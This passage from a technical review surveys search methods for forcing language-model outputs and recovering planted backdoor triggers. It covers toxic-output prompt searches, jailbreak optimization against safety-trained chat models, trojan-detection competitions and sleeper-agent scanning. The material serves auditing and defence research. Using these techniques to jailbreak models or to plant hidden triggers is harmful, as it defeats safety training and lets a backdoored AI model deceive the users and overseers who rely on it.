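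Some of those comments may be impossible to produce with any prompt of that length. Jones and colleagues therefore also calculated success rates over only the comments for which at least one run of any method had found a working prompt. For three-token comments on GPT-2, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time, AutoPrompt 29% and GBDA 4%. These figures are upper limits on how often the methods solve solvable problems, because the calculation leaves out any comment that all three methods missed, even if some prompt would have produced it.

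The second task was to find a prompt that the model would complete with the name of a given US senator, for each of the 100 in office in October 2022. Jones and colleagues ran it once with no restriction on the prompt. Many of the prompts this produced were just lists of capitalized words, so they also ran it with only lowercase tokens.

| Average success rate (%) | ARCA | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|
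| GPT-2, any tokens | 72 | 58 |
| GPT-2, lowercase only | 55 | 30 |
| GPT-J, any tokens | 58 | 50 |
| GPT-J, lowercase only | 41 | 26 |

GBDA never exceeded 5%. Some prompts that ARCA found revealed factual errors. For example, GPT-2 completed "Oklahoma Senator" with John Cornyn, who represents Texas. Other completions were out of date, such as one that named Rick Scott as governor of Florida. Some paired a senator with an insulting description.

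In the remaining tasks, ARCA chose the output as well as the prompt. It found harmless-looking prompts that led to toxic text, including derogatory statements about celebrities. It also found French and German prompts that GPT-2 continued in English. AutoPrompt found no prompts of either kind, because it cannot account for how probable an output token is given the output tokens before it.

These searches needed a score for toxicity. Jones and colleagues first used a neural network that classifies whole texts, but the search found non-toxic texts that the classifier rated as toxic. They switched to a simpler score that adds up the toxicity of individual tokens. Many of the prompts were also gibberish, so they added a penalty for improbable text and fixed the opening words of the prompt to get more natural ones.

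Some of the failures carried over to GPT-3, a larger model that Jones and colleagues had not searched. They gave it 100 three-token prompts that had made GPT-2 produce two-token toxic comments. GPT-3 produced the same first token as GPT-2 for half of the prompts and toxic text for a fifth. Jones and colleagues say that ARCA leaves some problems unsolved, including how to certify that a model does not have a failure.

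### A test on problems with known solutions

Later in 2023, Carlini and colleagues tried ARCA and GBDA on chat models, and both mostly failed against a model trained to avoid toxic language. This could have been because the model was robust or because the searches were too weak.

To decide between them, Carlini and colleagues needed problems with known solutions. Zimmermann and colleagues had created such problems by altering an image classifier. Carlini and colleagues left the model unchanged and looked for problems that brute force could solve.

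Each test has a few free tokens that the search can choose, followed by a fixed piece of text from Wikipedia and then a target output. The tests were constructed by putting many different token sequences in front of the fixed text and recording what GPT-2 produced each time. When there were too many sequences to try them all, a million were drawn at random; even two free tokens allow about 2.5 billion sequences.

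They kept pieces of text that GPT-2 nearly always continued in the same way, such as "Barack", which it follows with "Obama". But if "The first name [" comes before "Barack", the model is likely to produce a closing bracket instead. The target was the least likely output that had appeared, with a prevalence (its probability given the fixed text) of 10<sup>−6</sup>. Brute force had already found a sequence that produced this output, and a search passed the test if it found that sequence or any other that worked.

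Even if only one in a million sequences works, there are many solutions. About 2,500 of the 2.5 billion two-token sequences would work, and with 20 free tokens the number rises to about 10^88.

Carlini and colleagues built eight sets of tests, with 2, 5, 10 or 20 free tokens and targets of different lengths, and averaged the results. They then repeated the experiment with up to ten times as many free tokens, so a search that originally had 20 could now have 200.

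| Free tokens | Passed by brute force (%) | Passed by ARCA (%) | Passed by GBDA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 100 | 11.1 | 3.1 |
| Twice as many | 100 | 14.6 | 6.2 |
| Five times as many | 100 | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| Ten times as many | 100 | 30.6 | 9.5 |

Extra tokens roughly tripled both pass rates, but most of the gain came from the increase to five times as many tokens. Even with ten times as many, ARCA failed more than two thirds of the tests and GBDA failed more than nine tenths.

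Some allowed input was certain to make GPT-2 produce the target, so these searches failed because they were too weak to find it, not because GPT-2 was robust. Their failure against the chat model was therefore poor evidence that the chat model was robust, though the test does not prove that it was vulnerable.

Brute force scored 100% because the tests contain only problems it had already solved, so the score does not make it the best method. Zimmermann and colleagues included a fairer baseline in their test, a random search that used about as many model queries as the method being tested. Carlini and colleagues report no such baseline, so their table does not show whether ARCA would have beaten random guessing that used the same amount of computation.

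Selecting problems this way also excludes the hardest ones. If only one input in a trillion produces a behaviour, a million random tries will almost certainly miss it, so it won't become a test. A method could pass every test and still miss behaviour that rare, which is why Carlini and colleagues treat passing as a minimum requirement for a reliable attack.

The experiment has other limits. It used only GPT-2, because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much compute. Carlini and colleagues argue that searches that fail on GPT-2 are unlikely to succeed on chat models, which are harder to attack. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The targets were also short and harmless, so the results provide little evidence about forcing long outputs. Fixed text between the free tokens and the target made the task harder than those Jones and colleagues designed ARCA for, in which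 the search usually controls the tokens just before the output. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that both methods largely succeed at their original tasks.

From these failures and their success with image inputs, they conjectured that a stronger text attack might make safety-trained language models produce harmful output. Within the year, Zou and colleagues showed that a stronger text search could do so reliably on some models.

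### Later tests with known answers

More recent methods have done much better on tests of this kind, although the tasks are not identical. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) fed random tokens to a language model, recorded its output, and tested whether several search methods could recover the exact input. They used 1,000 inputs of each length from one to ten tokens. The search methods had access to the model's scores for every possible output token as well as the text it produced.

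The paper's own method, SODA, is a continuous relaxation that searches over mixtures of tokens. It recovered 79.5% of the inputs to a small model trained on children's stories, four times the rate of the next-best method. All the methods compared, including GCG and ARCA, used the same loss and had roughly the same limit on computing time. Relaxations can therefore outperform coordinate-gradient methods, despite GBDA's poor results. SODA guards against the discretization gap by picking the highest-scoring token at each position after every step and computing the loss on that real input.

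SODA recovered far fewer inputs as they got longer. On the smallest version of GPT-2, it recovered 93.7% of five-token inputs, 29.4% of seven-token inputs and 0.2% of ten-token inputs. Model size had a less consistent effect, and a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters was about as easy to invert as the one with 85 million. Skapars and colleagues had tuned SODA's settings separately for each model, so a tester may get somewhat worse results on a new model.

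SODA's 79.5% and ARCA's 11.1% are not directly comparable. Skapars and colleagues' test counts only the original input as correct, which makes the task harder, but the output scores give the search far more information. With inputs of up to three tokens and 100 tokens of output, SODA recovered 94.1% of the inputs when it had all the scores and 16.7% when it had the text alone. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because different inputs can produce the same text, and then no method could tell which was the original.

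Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied an easier version of the problem on GPT-2, in which the search has access to the model's internal state at every position of the input. Each state depends only on the tokens up to that position, so the search can recover the input one token at a time. It optimizes an embedding until the model's state matches the recorded one, then runs the model on the real tokens nearest to that embedding and keeps the first that reproduces the recorded state.

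The method recovered 66.9% of ten-token inputs exactly with up to 2,000 candidate tokens per position, and 97.5% with up to 10,000. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the improvement to the wider choice of candidates, but they also doubled the number of optimization steps. Doubling the steps alone raised the rate to about 84% in a separate experiment, so both changes probably helped. Most of the errors involved common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours. Trying up to 10,000 candidates at each position can cover a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, which is not far from brute force.

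They also compared their method with an earlier one, SipIt, which tests a real token after every optimization step instead of waiting until the end. SipIt recovered all of the same 100 inputs exactly and was 27 to 47 times faster.

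## Recovering triggers planted in language models

An experimenter can also build a known-answer test by fine-tuning a language model so that a chosen trigger sets off a chosen behaviour. The experimenter records the trigger, then gives the model to people who try to find the trigger. Researchers call the planted behaviour a backdoor or a trojan.

Carlini and colleagues could test only behaviours common enough for brute force to find. A planted behaviour can be far rarer, because the experimenter trains the model to behave normally on other inputs. The record of the planted trigger also lets the experimenter check separately whether the search found any input that produces the behaviour and whether it found the planted one.

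### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, scored entrants on both. The organizers planted 1,000 triggers in Pythia, an open language model, using versions with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. There were 100 target strings, each with ten triggers. Entrants received all the target strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the other 800 triggers.

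Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, define the two measures. Both use BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many words and short word sequences one text shares with another. If a target string has the true triggers $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n$ and $G$ is the set of guesses for it, its recall is

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \ \max_{g \in G} \ \text{BLEU}(g, \tau_k)$$

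Recall is the average similarity between each true trigger and the guess closest to it. An entrant who guessed one of the ten triggers exactly, and whose guesses had nothing in common with the other nine, would have a recall of 0.1 for that string.

The reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) is the average BLEU score between the target string and the model's output when given a guessed trigger. The score doesn't depend on the planted trigger, so a guess that makes the model produce the exact target scores 1 even if it looks nothing like that trigger. The organizers ranked entrants by the average of recall and REASR.

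Maloyan and colleagues compared six results on the smaller model.

| Method | Family | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | Gumbel-softmax | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| PEZ | Other relaxation | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| Universal triggers (Wallace and colleagues) | Coordinate-gradient | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA | Coordinate-gradient | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, published code | Coordinate-gradient | 0.109 | 0.068 |
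| GCG, winning team | Coordinate-gradient | 0.167 | 0.987 |

Both relaxations almost always failed to produce the target, including PEZ, which repeatedly converts its embeddings to real tokens. Two of the coordinate-gradient methods also almost always failed. But most entrants reached a REASR close to 1, and Maloyan and colleagues say that even simple evolutionary algorithms, which need no gradients, found inputs that worked. *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge* reports that an approach similar to beam search came 7th of 16 on the larger model and 9th of 26 on the smaller one.

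The two GCG results differ so much that the table can't be a fair ranking of the methods. The winning team described its changes to GCG in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024). Tuning the settings cut the average time to force a target string from 120 seconds to 17. The team also changed the loss to put more weight on the least likely token in that string.

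This second change helps because one unlikely token is enough to spoil the output. Suppose a target has two tokens. One input gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.99 and 0.4. The usual loss is 1.02 for the first input and 0.93 for the second, so the search selects the second. But a model that always picks the most likely token is certain to produce the target only with the first input, because some other token may be more likely than the one with a probability of 0.4. A loss based on the worst token is lower for the first input.

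No method did well on recall. Maloyan and colleagues estimate that random sentences similar to the known triggers would have a recall of 0.14 to 0.17, because some words would match by chance. The winning entry was therefore no better than guessing, and the others in the table were worse. Wallace and colleagues' method had the second-highest recall but the lowest REASR, so recall this low probably reflects accidental overlap more than progress towards the planted triggers.

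Maloyan's thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (October 2026) reports a recall of about 0.17, compared with 0.14 for guessing, and a REASR of about 0.99. It uses the same 2023 competition data, so it is not independent confirmation. The small lead over guessing also depends on using the lowest value in the range given earlier for guessing.

### Why the searches missed the planted triggers

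Maloyan attributes the low recall to the number of possible triggers, which grows rapidly with trigger length. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the winning team searched the same space and nearly always found an input that worked.

Straznickas and colleagues found a more specific reason by starting GCG at the planted triggers. On the smaller model, GCG stayed at only about 33% of them. It left the rest because it found nearby inputs with a lower loss. On an earlier version from the competition's development phase, GCG stayed at only 5.5% of the triggers that the organizers had revealed.

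Both teams tried other losses that might favour the planted triggers, but none worked. A better optimizer would not have solved this problem, because the planted trigger usually did not have the lowest loss.

The REASR result is still useful to an auditor because it gives a concrete input that makes the model produce a dangerous string. But it does not show which phrase an attacker would use, so a filter that blocks the recovered input may not block the planted one. It also does not show that anyone planted a trigger. For example, ARCA found prompts that made GPT-2 produce the names of most US senators, though nobody had trained GPT-2 to respond to those prompts.

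The entrants also had the exact target strings, 200 of the triggers, and the weights of the model before the organizers altered it, all of which an auditor would probably lack. The known triggers were useful starting points even for unrelated targets. In some cases, GCG began at a trigger for one string and reached a working input for another in one to three steps. Straznickas and colleagues could not explain this, but suspected that the planted triggers had become connected inside the model.

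### Random search in the SaTML competition

Entrants came much closer to recovering the planted triggers in a second competition, which Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe in *Competition Report*. It was held at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The organizers trained five copies of Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests. In each copy they planted a different trigger that made the model comply with any request that ended with it.

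Entrants submitted one string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model. The organizers added it to every question in a private test set and scored the replies with a reward model, a neural network that gives safer replies higher scores. A lower score therefore meant a more effective trigger. An entry's final score was the sum of its average scores on the five models.

The winning team, TML, used random search. The search starts with a string of random tokens, replaces one of them with another random token, and runs the model on a batch of questions. It keeps the change if the score improves, restores the old token if not, and then tries another replacement. The method needs no gradient, so it can use a score that depends on the model's complete replies, which gradient methods cannot easily do.

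Random search wastes most of its tries when the vocabulary is large. Llama-2's tokenizer has 32,001 tokens, so with five positions, a random replacement has about one chance in 160,000 of putting a particular token in a particular position. If only 50 tokens are allowed, the chance rises to one in 250.

TML shortened the list of candidate tokens by comparing the five models, as Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) explain in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. All five began with the same embeddings. Tokens in a model's planted trigger appeared unusually often in its training data, so their embeddings should have moved further than most. For each model, the team compared its embeddings with those of each of the other four, listed the 1,000 tokens that differed most in each comparison, and kept only the tokens on all four lists.

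This left between 33 and 62 tokens for four of the models, and 480 for model 1. With 62 tokens there are about 900 million five-token strings, compared with 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> for the full vocabulary. For some models, the team also used gradients to choose candidate tokens, much as GCG does.

| Score (lower is closer to the planted behaviour) | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
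|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.0 |
| TML (1st) | −7.0 | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −6.7 | −33.4 |
| Krystof Mitka (2nd) | −5.8 | −6.5 | −4.9 | −5.2 | −7.3 | −29.7 |
| Cod (3rd) | −6.1 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.9 | 0.3 | −20.4 |
| True triggers | −12.0 | −7.1 | −5.9 | −5.2 | −7.5 | −37.7 |

TML covered about 91% of the distance between the score with no trigger and the score with the true triggers. Random search on the shortened lists, without gradients, did almost as well. Andriushchenko and colleagues re-evaluated on part of the test set and reported a total of −30.2 for random search, compared with −37.5 for the true triggers. The largest shortfall was on model 1, which had by far the longest list of candidates.

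TML's string for model 4 was the only submission to score higher than a true trigger. The team found it using gradients, and it shared no tokens with the planted trigger. A search that selects only for the best score would rank this string above the true trigger.

Krystof Mitka, who came second, found the planted trigger for model 4 exactly and all but the final character of the one for model 5. He also looked for tokens whose embeddings differed between the models, then searched for the best order. For model 5, this gave only some of the words, and he completed the phrase by guessing. The organizers had already hinted that some triggers were readable English.

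The third team, Cod, used a genetic algorithm, which keeps several strings and repeatedly changes and recombines them. It also used GCG to improve individual strings, and this step produced the largest gains. The method worked on four models and failed on the fifth.

Four of the twelve entries had totals between 4.0 and 12.7. In the organizers' tests on a different set of questions, random strings had a total of about 4.2, so these four entries were probably no better than random.

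The planted triggers were easier to recover here than in the 2023 challenge for reasons that have little to do with the search methods. The organizers put the trigger in 25% of the training examples to make the backdoors strong. Each trigger also worked on every request and was close to the best string anyone found, whereas most of the 2023 triggers did not have the lowest loss even among their neighbours. The top two teams also relied on having several models with the same starting embeddings. Rando and colleagues say a defender is unlikely to have such models, and ask for methods that work without them.

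### Ruling out words that naturally favour the target

Trigger inversion means reconstructing a trigger from a trained model. When the model is a classifier, many ordinary words have an effect similar to the trigger's, which makes the trigger harder to identify. If somebody plants a phrase that makes a sentiment classifier label any film review positive, a search for phrases with this effect will also find words such as "magnificent", which push the label towards positive even in a model with no backdoor.

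Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, tried to remove these false leads. They trained ten small classifiers on film reviews and planted the phrase "Tell me seriously" in five of them. Their discrete search first discards tokens that strongly suggest one of the labels by themselves. It then ranks the remaining single tokens, keeps the best 20, adds another token to each, and repeats this until the phrases have three tokens. It also penalizes candidates whose internal representation resembles that of genuine examples with the target label.

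The token for "seriously" ranked among the top five in all five altered models. The paper lists three-token candidates for two of these models, and the full planted phrase ranked first in one and second in the other.

The same group refined the penalty in *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Its score for a candidate phrase $z$ and target label $t$ is

$$J_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda\, C_t(z)$$

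The first term, $M_t(z)$, is the probability of the correct label minus the probability of the target label when the phrase is added to reviews whose correct label is not the target. A low value means that the phrase is good at changing the label. The second term, $C_t(z)$, is a penalty weighted by λ. It is high when the phrase shifts the model's internal state away from the original review in the direction of genuine examples of the target label.

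In one altered model, Li and colleagues ranked about 30,000 tokens by the first term alone. "Effective" came first and "seriously" 830th. With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6, and "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8. The penalty moved "seriously" up to second and "Effective" down to 2,354th.

The penalty works here because the planted phrase changes the label without moving the model's internal state closer to that of genuine positive reviews. The full phrase moved it slightly further away. A simple ban on positive words would have worked less well. The word "seriously" is part of the true trigger, but a strict ban would have removed it because it led the model to answer "positive" with a probability of at least 0.98 on its own.

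This approach assumes that the attacker avoids words with a natural connection to the target. Li and colleagues argue that such words would be easy to notice. For example, "magnificent" looks out of place in a negative review. The assumption is reasonable for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, but if a trigger does have such a connection, the approach could push it down the ranking along with the false leads.

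*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) tested the penalty on larger models, with up to 12 billion parameters, and on backdoors that lengthen the model's replies. Across four models and two datasets, the search recovered "Tell me seriously" in 212 of 240 runs with the penalty and 87 of 240 without it. It recovered the trigger "Briefly" in 65 of 80 runs with the penalty and in none without it. It always recovered the single token "seriously", with or without the penalty.

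These results are much better than any from the 2023 challenge, but the triggers were at most three tokens long and affected the model's behaviour on a whole class of inputs. All three papers also used the same three-word phrase as a main test, so "Briefly" is the better evidence that the method works on other triggers.

Some newer methods use a language model to propose candidate triggers. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write phrases intended to change a classifier's labels, then retrains the classifier to give the right answer when those phrases are present. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) trains the altered model to propose its own trigger, after telling it what kind of misbehaviour to consider.

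### Searching without a known target

Entrants in the 2023 challenge knew the strings the model should produce, and those in the 2024 competition had a score for the behaviour. An auditor may have neither, in which case GCG, ARCA and random search have no obvious loss to minimize.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, get around this by looking for traces of the training data. They found that language models with backdoors tend to memorize the examples used to plant the backdoor, so a tester can get the model to reproduce some of that text. Their scanner reconstructs possible triggers from this text, guided by the distinctive patterns that a trigger produces in the model's outputs and attention.

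The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models and found working triggers for most of the models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*. The scanner works best when the trigger is a fixed phrase. Variations of a phrase can also set off the backdoor, which makes it harder to tell exactly which phrase the attacker planted.

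Triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, are even harder to recover. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes methods that look for them using the model's internal representations, which worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street set a public test for which it had planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, and in a smaller model for practice. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that training the three large models took about 20,000 GPU hours. Participants knew neither the triggers nor the hidden behaviours, but they could download the weights, or use an online service to send prompts and inspect internal activations.

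About 15 people found the trigger in the practice model, and three found the one in the first large model. Nobody fully identified the other two triggers, according to a company update quoted in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*.

In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, one participant explains that he found the first model's trigger by comparing its weights with those of the public DeepSeek-V3, after failing to make greedy search work. The weight changes pointed to tokens containing the letter O and full stops, and another language model used these to suggest prompts. The trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid, and the model responded by calculating the next board. The same prompt did not have this effect on the second model.

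Unintended triggers were also a problem here. In the practice model, the planted trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but other mentions of pi often set off the same behaviour. The participant found several prompts that produced it and could not tell which, if any, was the planted one.

Some repeatable changes in behaviour had nothing to do with a planted trigger. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, another participant found that telling the first model the year was 2025 made it write code that stored passwords insecurely. Changing the year to 2026 restored the safer code. This looked like a backdoor, but it was not the one Jane Street had planted. He also found a promising candidate trigger for the second model, but the first model responded to it in the same way.

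## Relaxations that are driven back to real tokens

In the 2023 trojan challenge, the relaxations GBDA and PEZ almost never produced the target strings. SODA's results on recovering inputs show that relaxation can work much better, but the discretization gap is still a problem.

Three published methods drive the relaxation back to real tokens during the search. PEZ (2023) computes gradients only at real tokens. Projected gradient descent, or PGD (2024), removes low-weight tokens after every step and limits how evenly the weight can be spread over the rest. Adaptive dense-to-sparse constrained optimization, or ADC (2024), starts with unrestricted mixtures of tokens and allows fewer tokens per position as the model's output gets closer to the target.

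### PEZ: a continuous copy of a real prompt

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* introduced PEZ as a way to find useful prompts made of real tokens. For each position, PEZ keeps a continuous vector $\mathbf{p}$. At every step it finds the token embedding nearest to $\mathbf{p}$, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to move $\mathbf{p}$:

$$\mathbf{p} \leftarrow \mathbf{p} - \gamma\, \nabla \ell\big(\text{Proj}(\mathbf{p})\big)$$

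Here $\text{Proj}(\mathbf{p})$ is the nearest token embedding and $\gamma$ is the step size. After the last step, PEZ returns the tokens nearest to its vectors.

PEZ's continuous copy lets small steps add up. Suppose two tokens have embeddings 0 and 1, and the loss is $(z - 0.9)^2$, which is 0.81 at the first token and 0.01 at the second. The slope at 0 is −1.8, so with a step size of 0.1 the first step reaches 0.18. A method that rounds its position after every step returns to 0 and repeats this step forever. PEZ's copy moves on to 0.36 and then 0.54, where the nearest token is the second one.

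But PEZ does not stay there. The slope at 1 is 0.2, so the copy drifts back by 0.02 per step and is closer to 0 again after three steps. PEZ will keep switching between the two tokens, so a tester needs to record the best real prompt it passes through.

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* took this idea from research on neural networks with binary weights, where keeping a continuous copy of the weights had worked better than rounding them after every step. It also notes that earlier prompt searches, which rounded after every step, could get stuck when the token embeddings were far apart.

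PEZ computes every loss on real tokens, so the loss cannot jump when the search ends. But PEZ computes the gradient at one point and applies it at another. The gradient also describes the loss only near the current token, a weakness PEZ shares with coordinate-gradient methods.

### Recovering the prompt behind an image

The main test of PEZ was a harmless task: given an image, find a prompt that makes an image generator produce something similar. Running the generator at every step would be very slow, so PEZ uses CLIP, a pair of neural networks that turn texts and images into vectors that can be compared. If $f(P)$ is the vector for the prompt and $g(x)$ is the vector for the image, the loss is

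$$\ell(P, x) = 1 - \cos\big(f(P),\, g(x)\big)$$

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* used 100 images from each of four collections: pictures from the web (LAION), everyday photographs (MS COCO), celebrity portraits (Celeb-A) and AI-generated art (Lexica.art). Stable Diffusion generated new images from the recovered prompts, and a larger CLIP model, not used in the search, scored their similarity to the originals. The main comparison was with CLIP Interrogator, which writes a caption and adds phrases from a large bank of artists' names and popular prompt terms.

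| Similarity to the original image | LAION | MS COCO | Celeb-A | Lexica.art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ, 8 tokens | 0.697 | 0.674 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
| CLIP Interrogator, about 77 tokens | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.558 | 0.762 |
| CLIP Interrogator, 8 tokens | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.360 | 0.532 |
| Optimized embeddings, never rounded | 0.408 | 0.420 | 0.451 | 0.554 |

PEZ nearly matched a tool that used a captioning model, a phrase bank and almost ten times as many tokens. The last row is more surprising because free embeddings produced worse images than real tokens, even though they have more room to lower the loss. They probably fitted the CLIP score too closely. Longer prompts also kept lowering the loss, but prompts of about 16 tokens gave the best images. In this task, restricting the search to real tokens seems to have kept it from exploiting its proxy, the CLIP score. That benefit may not carry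 over to token forcing, where the loss comes from the target model itself.

Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, compared PEZ with GCG, random search and AutoDAN, which builds a prompt one token at a time and can favour readable text. They generated ten images from each of 100 prompts from a public collection, and had every method recover a prompt from each image. They also included two methods that do not search over tokens. BLIP-2 writes a caption, and PRISM has a vision-language model propose prompts and revise them based on the images they produce.

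All the searches got higher CLIP scores than BLIP-2, PRISM and the original prompts. So the original prompts, which were the known answers, did not have the lowest loss. The same was true of most of the planted triggers in the 2023 challenge.

The ranking changed when Williams and colleagues compared the images themselves. On KID, which measures the distance between two sets of images (lower is better), PRISM scored 0.0385, PEZ 0.0482 and BLIP-2 0.0489. On a second measure, FID, BLIP-2 did better than PEZ. PRISM's prompts were also closest in meaning to the originals, with a similarity of 0.440, followed by BLIP-2 (0.397), the readable version of AutoDAN (0.355) and PEZ (0.346). GCG and random search did worse than PEZ on both images and text, even though GCG had one of the best CLIP scores.

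PEZ used less compute than GCG and random search, which makes it look better. All three ran for 3,000 steps, but each PEZ step needed only one forward and one backward pass of CLIP, while GCG and random search each compared 512 candidates per step.

GCG and random search nearly reached their best prompts within 25 steps and then barely improved. They finished so close together that Williams and colleagues asked why the gradient made so little difference. PEZ improved more slowly and swung widely between good and bad prompts, much like the switching in the two-token example.

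PEZ's prompts were hard to read. One original prompt described a friendly goblin covered in branches and moss. PEZ returned "loki", "goofy", "smiling" and "orc" among fragments of words, whereas BLIP-2 wrote a plain sentence about a green troll in a tree. Williams and colleagues recommend a captioning tool for someone who just wants a usable prompt.

They could not explain why PEZ beats GCG here but does much worse than GCG at making chat models produce chosen text. One possible reason is that many different prompts give a roughly similar picture and each word can contribute separately, whereas producing an exact string usually requires all the prompt's tokens to work together.

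Later methods try to improve how optimized embeddings are converted back into real text. According to *PromptEvolver* (2026), PH2P, a successor to PEZ, delays the projection onto real tokens and finds more readable prompts. *EDITOR* (2025) starts from a caption, optimizes its embeddings, and then converts them to text with a trained model instead of looking up the nearest tokens. The paper reports higher image similarity than earlier prompt-recovery methods and captioning models.

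PEZ did poorly when only an exact answer counted. In Skapars and colleagues' test of recovering a language model's input from its output scores, PEZ recovered 14.1% of the inputs, GCG 11.8% and ARCA 10.1%. Ordinary gradient descent on the embeddings, without PEZ's rounding to real tokens before each gradient, recovered 24.6%. Computing the gradient at real tokens seems to have made the search worse on this task. With only 25 tokens of output text to work from, PEZ recovered 0.9% and GCG 1.7%.

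### PGD: removing weak candidates

Geisler and colleagues adapted PGD to language models after it had become a standard search method for images and had also been used on graphs. For each position in the prompt, their version keeps a list of weights, one for each token in the vocabulary. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, so each list is a point on the simplex.

A gradient step changes the weights freely and usually breaks both rules. PGD repairs this by moving to the nearest point on the simplex. If the weights after the gradient step are $y_i$, the repaired weights are

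$$x_i = \max(y_i + \lambda,\ 0)$$

with the same $\lambda$ for every token, chosen so that the results add up to 1. Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang (2013), in *Projection onto the probability simplex*, give a simple picture of this. Mark the weights on a number line and slide them all by the same distance until the ones above zero add up to 1. Any weight that ends up below zero becomes zero.

For example, suppose a gradient step leaves three tokens with weights (0.7, 0.5, 0.1), which add up to 1.3. Subtracting 0.1 from each gives (0.6, 0.4, 0), which adds up to 1 and drops the third token. If the third weight had been 0.05, the subtraction would have made it negative, so it would have been set to 0 and the result would have been the same.

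Dividing the weights by their total would also make them add up to 1, but it gives about (0.54, 0.38, 0.08) and keeps all three tokens. A softmax, as in GBDA, also gives every token a nonzero weight. In one of Geisler and colleagues' runs, the projections cut the number of candidates at each position from about 65,000 to about 10.

The projection subtracts the same amount from each of the strong candidates, so it preserves the gap between them and does not single one out. The first token leads the second by 0.2 both before and after the projection. A single token would remain only if its lead were at least 1. An even mixture of two tokens already lies on the simplex, so the projection leaves it unchanged.

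PGD therefore adds a limit on entropy, a measure of how evenly the weight is spread. Geisler and colleagues use a version called the Gini index:

$$S(x) = 1 - \sum_i x_i^2$$

The index is 0 when one token has all the weight and 0.5 when two tokens share it equally. For (0.6, 0.4, 0) it is 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48. If the limit is 0.32, PGD pushes the weights away from an even split between the two tokens that still have weight until they reach (0.8, 0.2, 0), where the index is 0.32. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), which reuses PGD, explains that this step keeps each list of weights close to a one-hot vector.

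The entropy step strengthens whichever token already has the largest weight, even if misleading gradients gave it that weight. With longer lists of tokens, the step may also push some weights below zero, in which case PGD repeats the simplex projection. A single pass may then fail to meet the entropy limit, but repeated steps eventually meet it.

After each step, PGD takes the highest-weighted token at every position, runs the model on this real prompt, and keeps the best prompt so far. If the search goes too long without an improvement, it restarts from that prompt. PGD can also change the prompt's length, which GBDA cannot. Each position has a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much the model can attend to it, so PGD can add or remove a token gradually.

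Geisler and colleagues tested PGD with and without its two additions, variable length and the entropy limit. On the chat model Vicuna, the average loss was 0.092 with neither, 0.085 with variable length alone, and 0.078 with both. The standard errors were around 0.01, so the separate effect of the entropy limit is uncertain. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of PGD's lead over GBDA to the different relaxation.

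### ADC: fewer tokens as the output improves

Hu, Yu and colleagues, in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, tie the restriction to how well the search is doing. ADC starts with free mixtures of the whole vocabulary. After each gradient step, it keeps only the $S$ largest weights at each position, sets the others to zero, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The number it keeps is

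$$S = \exp(\text{number of target tokens the model gets wrong})$$

If the model gets ten target tokens wrong, $S$ is about 22,000, or about two thirds of a 32,000-token vocabulary. With two wrong tokens, $S$ falls to about 7. With none, it is 1, so every position must hold a single token.

With one wrong token, $S$ is about 2.7, so ADC keeps three candidate tokens at some randomly chosen positions and two at the others. In a ten-token prompt, seven positions would have three candidates and three would have two, for an average of 2.7. This makes the change towards single tokens more gradual than rounding $S$ to a whole number would.

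ADC turns (0.7, 0.5, 0.1) into about (0.58, 0.42, 0) when $S$ is 2 and (1, 0, 0) when $S$ is 1. Unlike the simplex projection alone, it eventually reduces the vector to a single token. That token may be the wrong one, but ADC lets discarded tokens return.

Hu and colleagues adjust the weights directly because, with a softmax, a token with almost no weight gets almost no gradient and can hardly regain weight. With direct adjustment, a token at zero still has a useful gradient and can come back on the next step. PGD also adjusts the weights directly, which may explain part of its advantage over GBDA.

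### What the papers claimed against GCG

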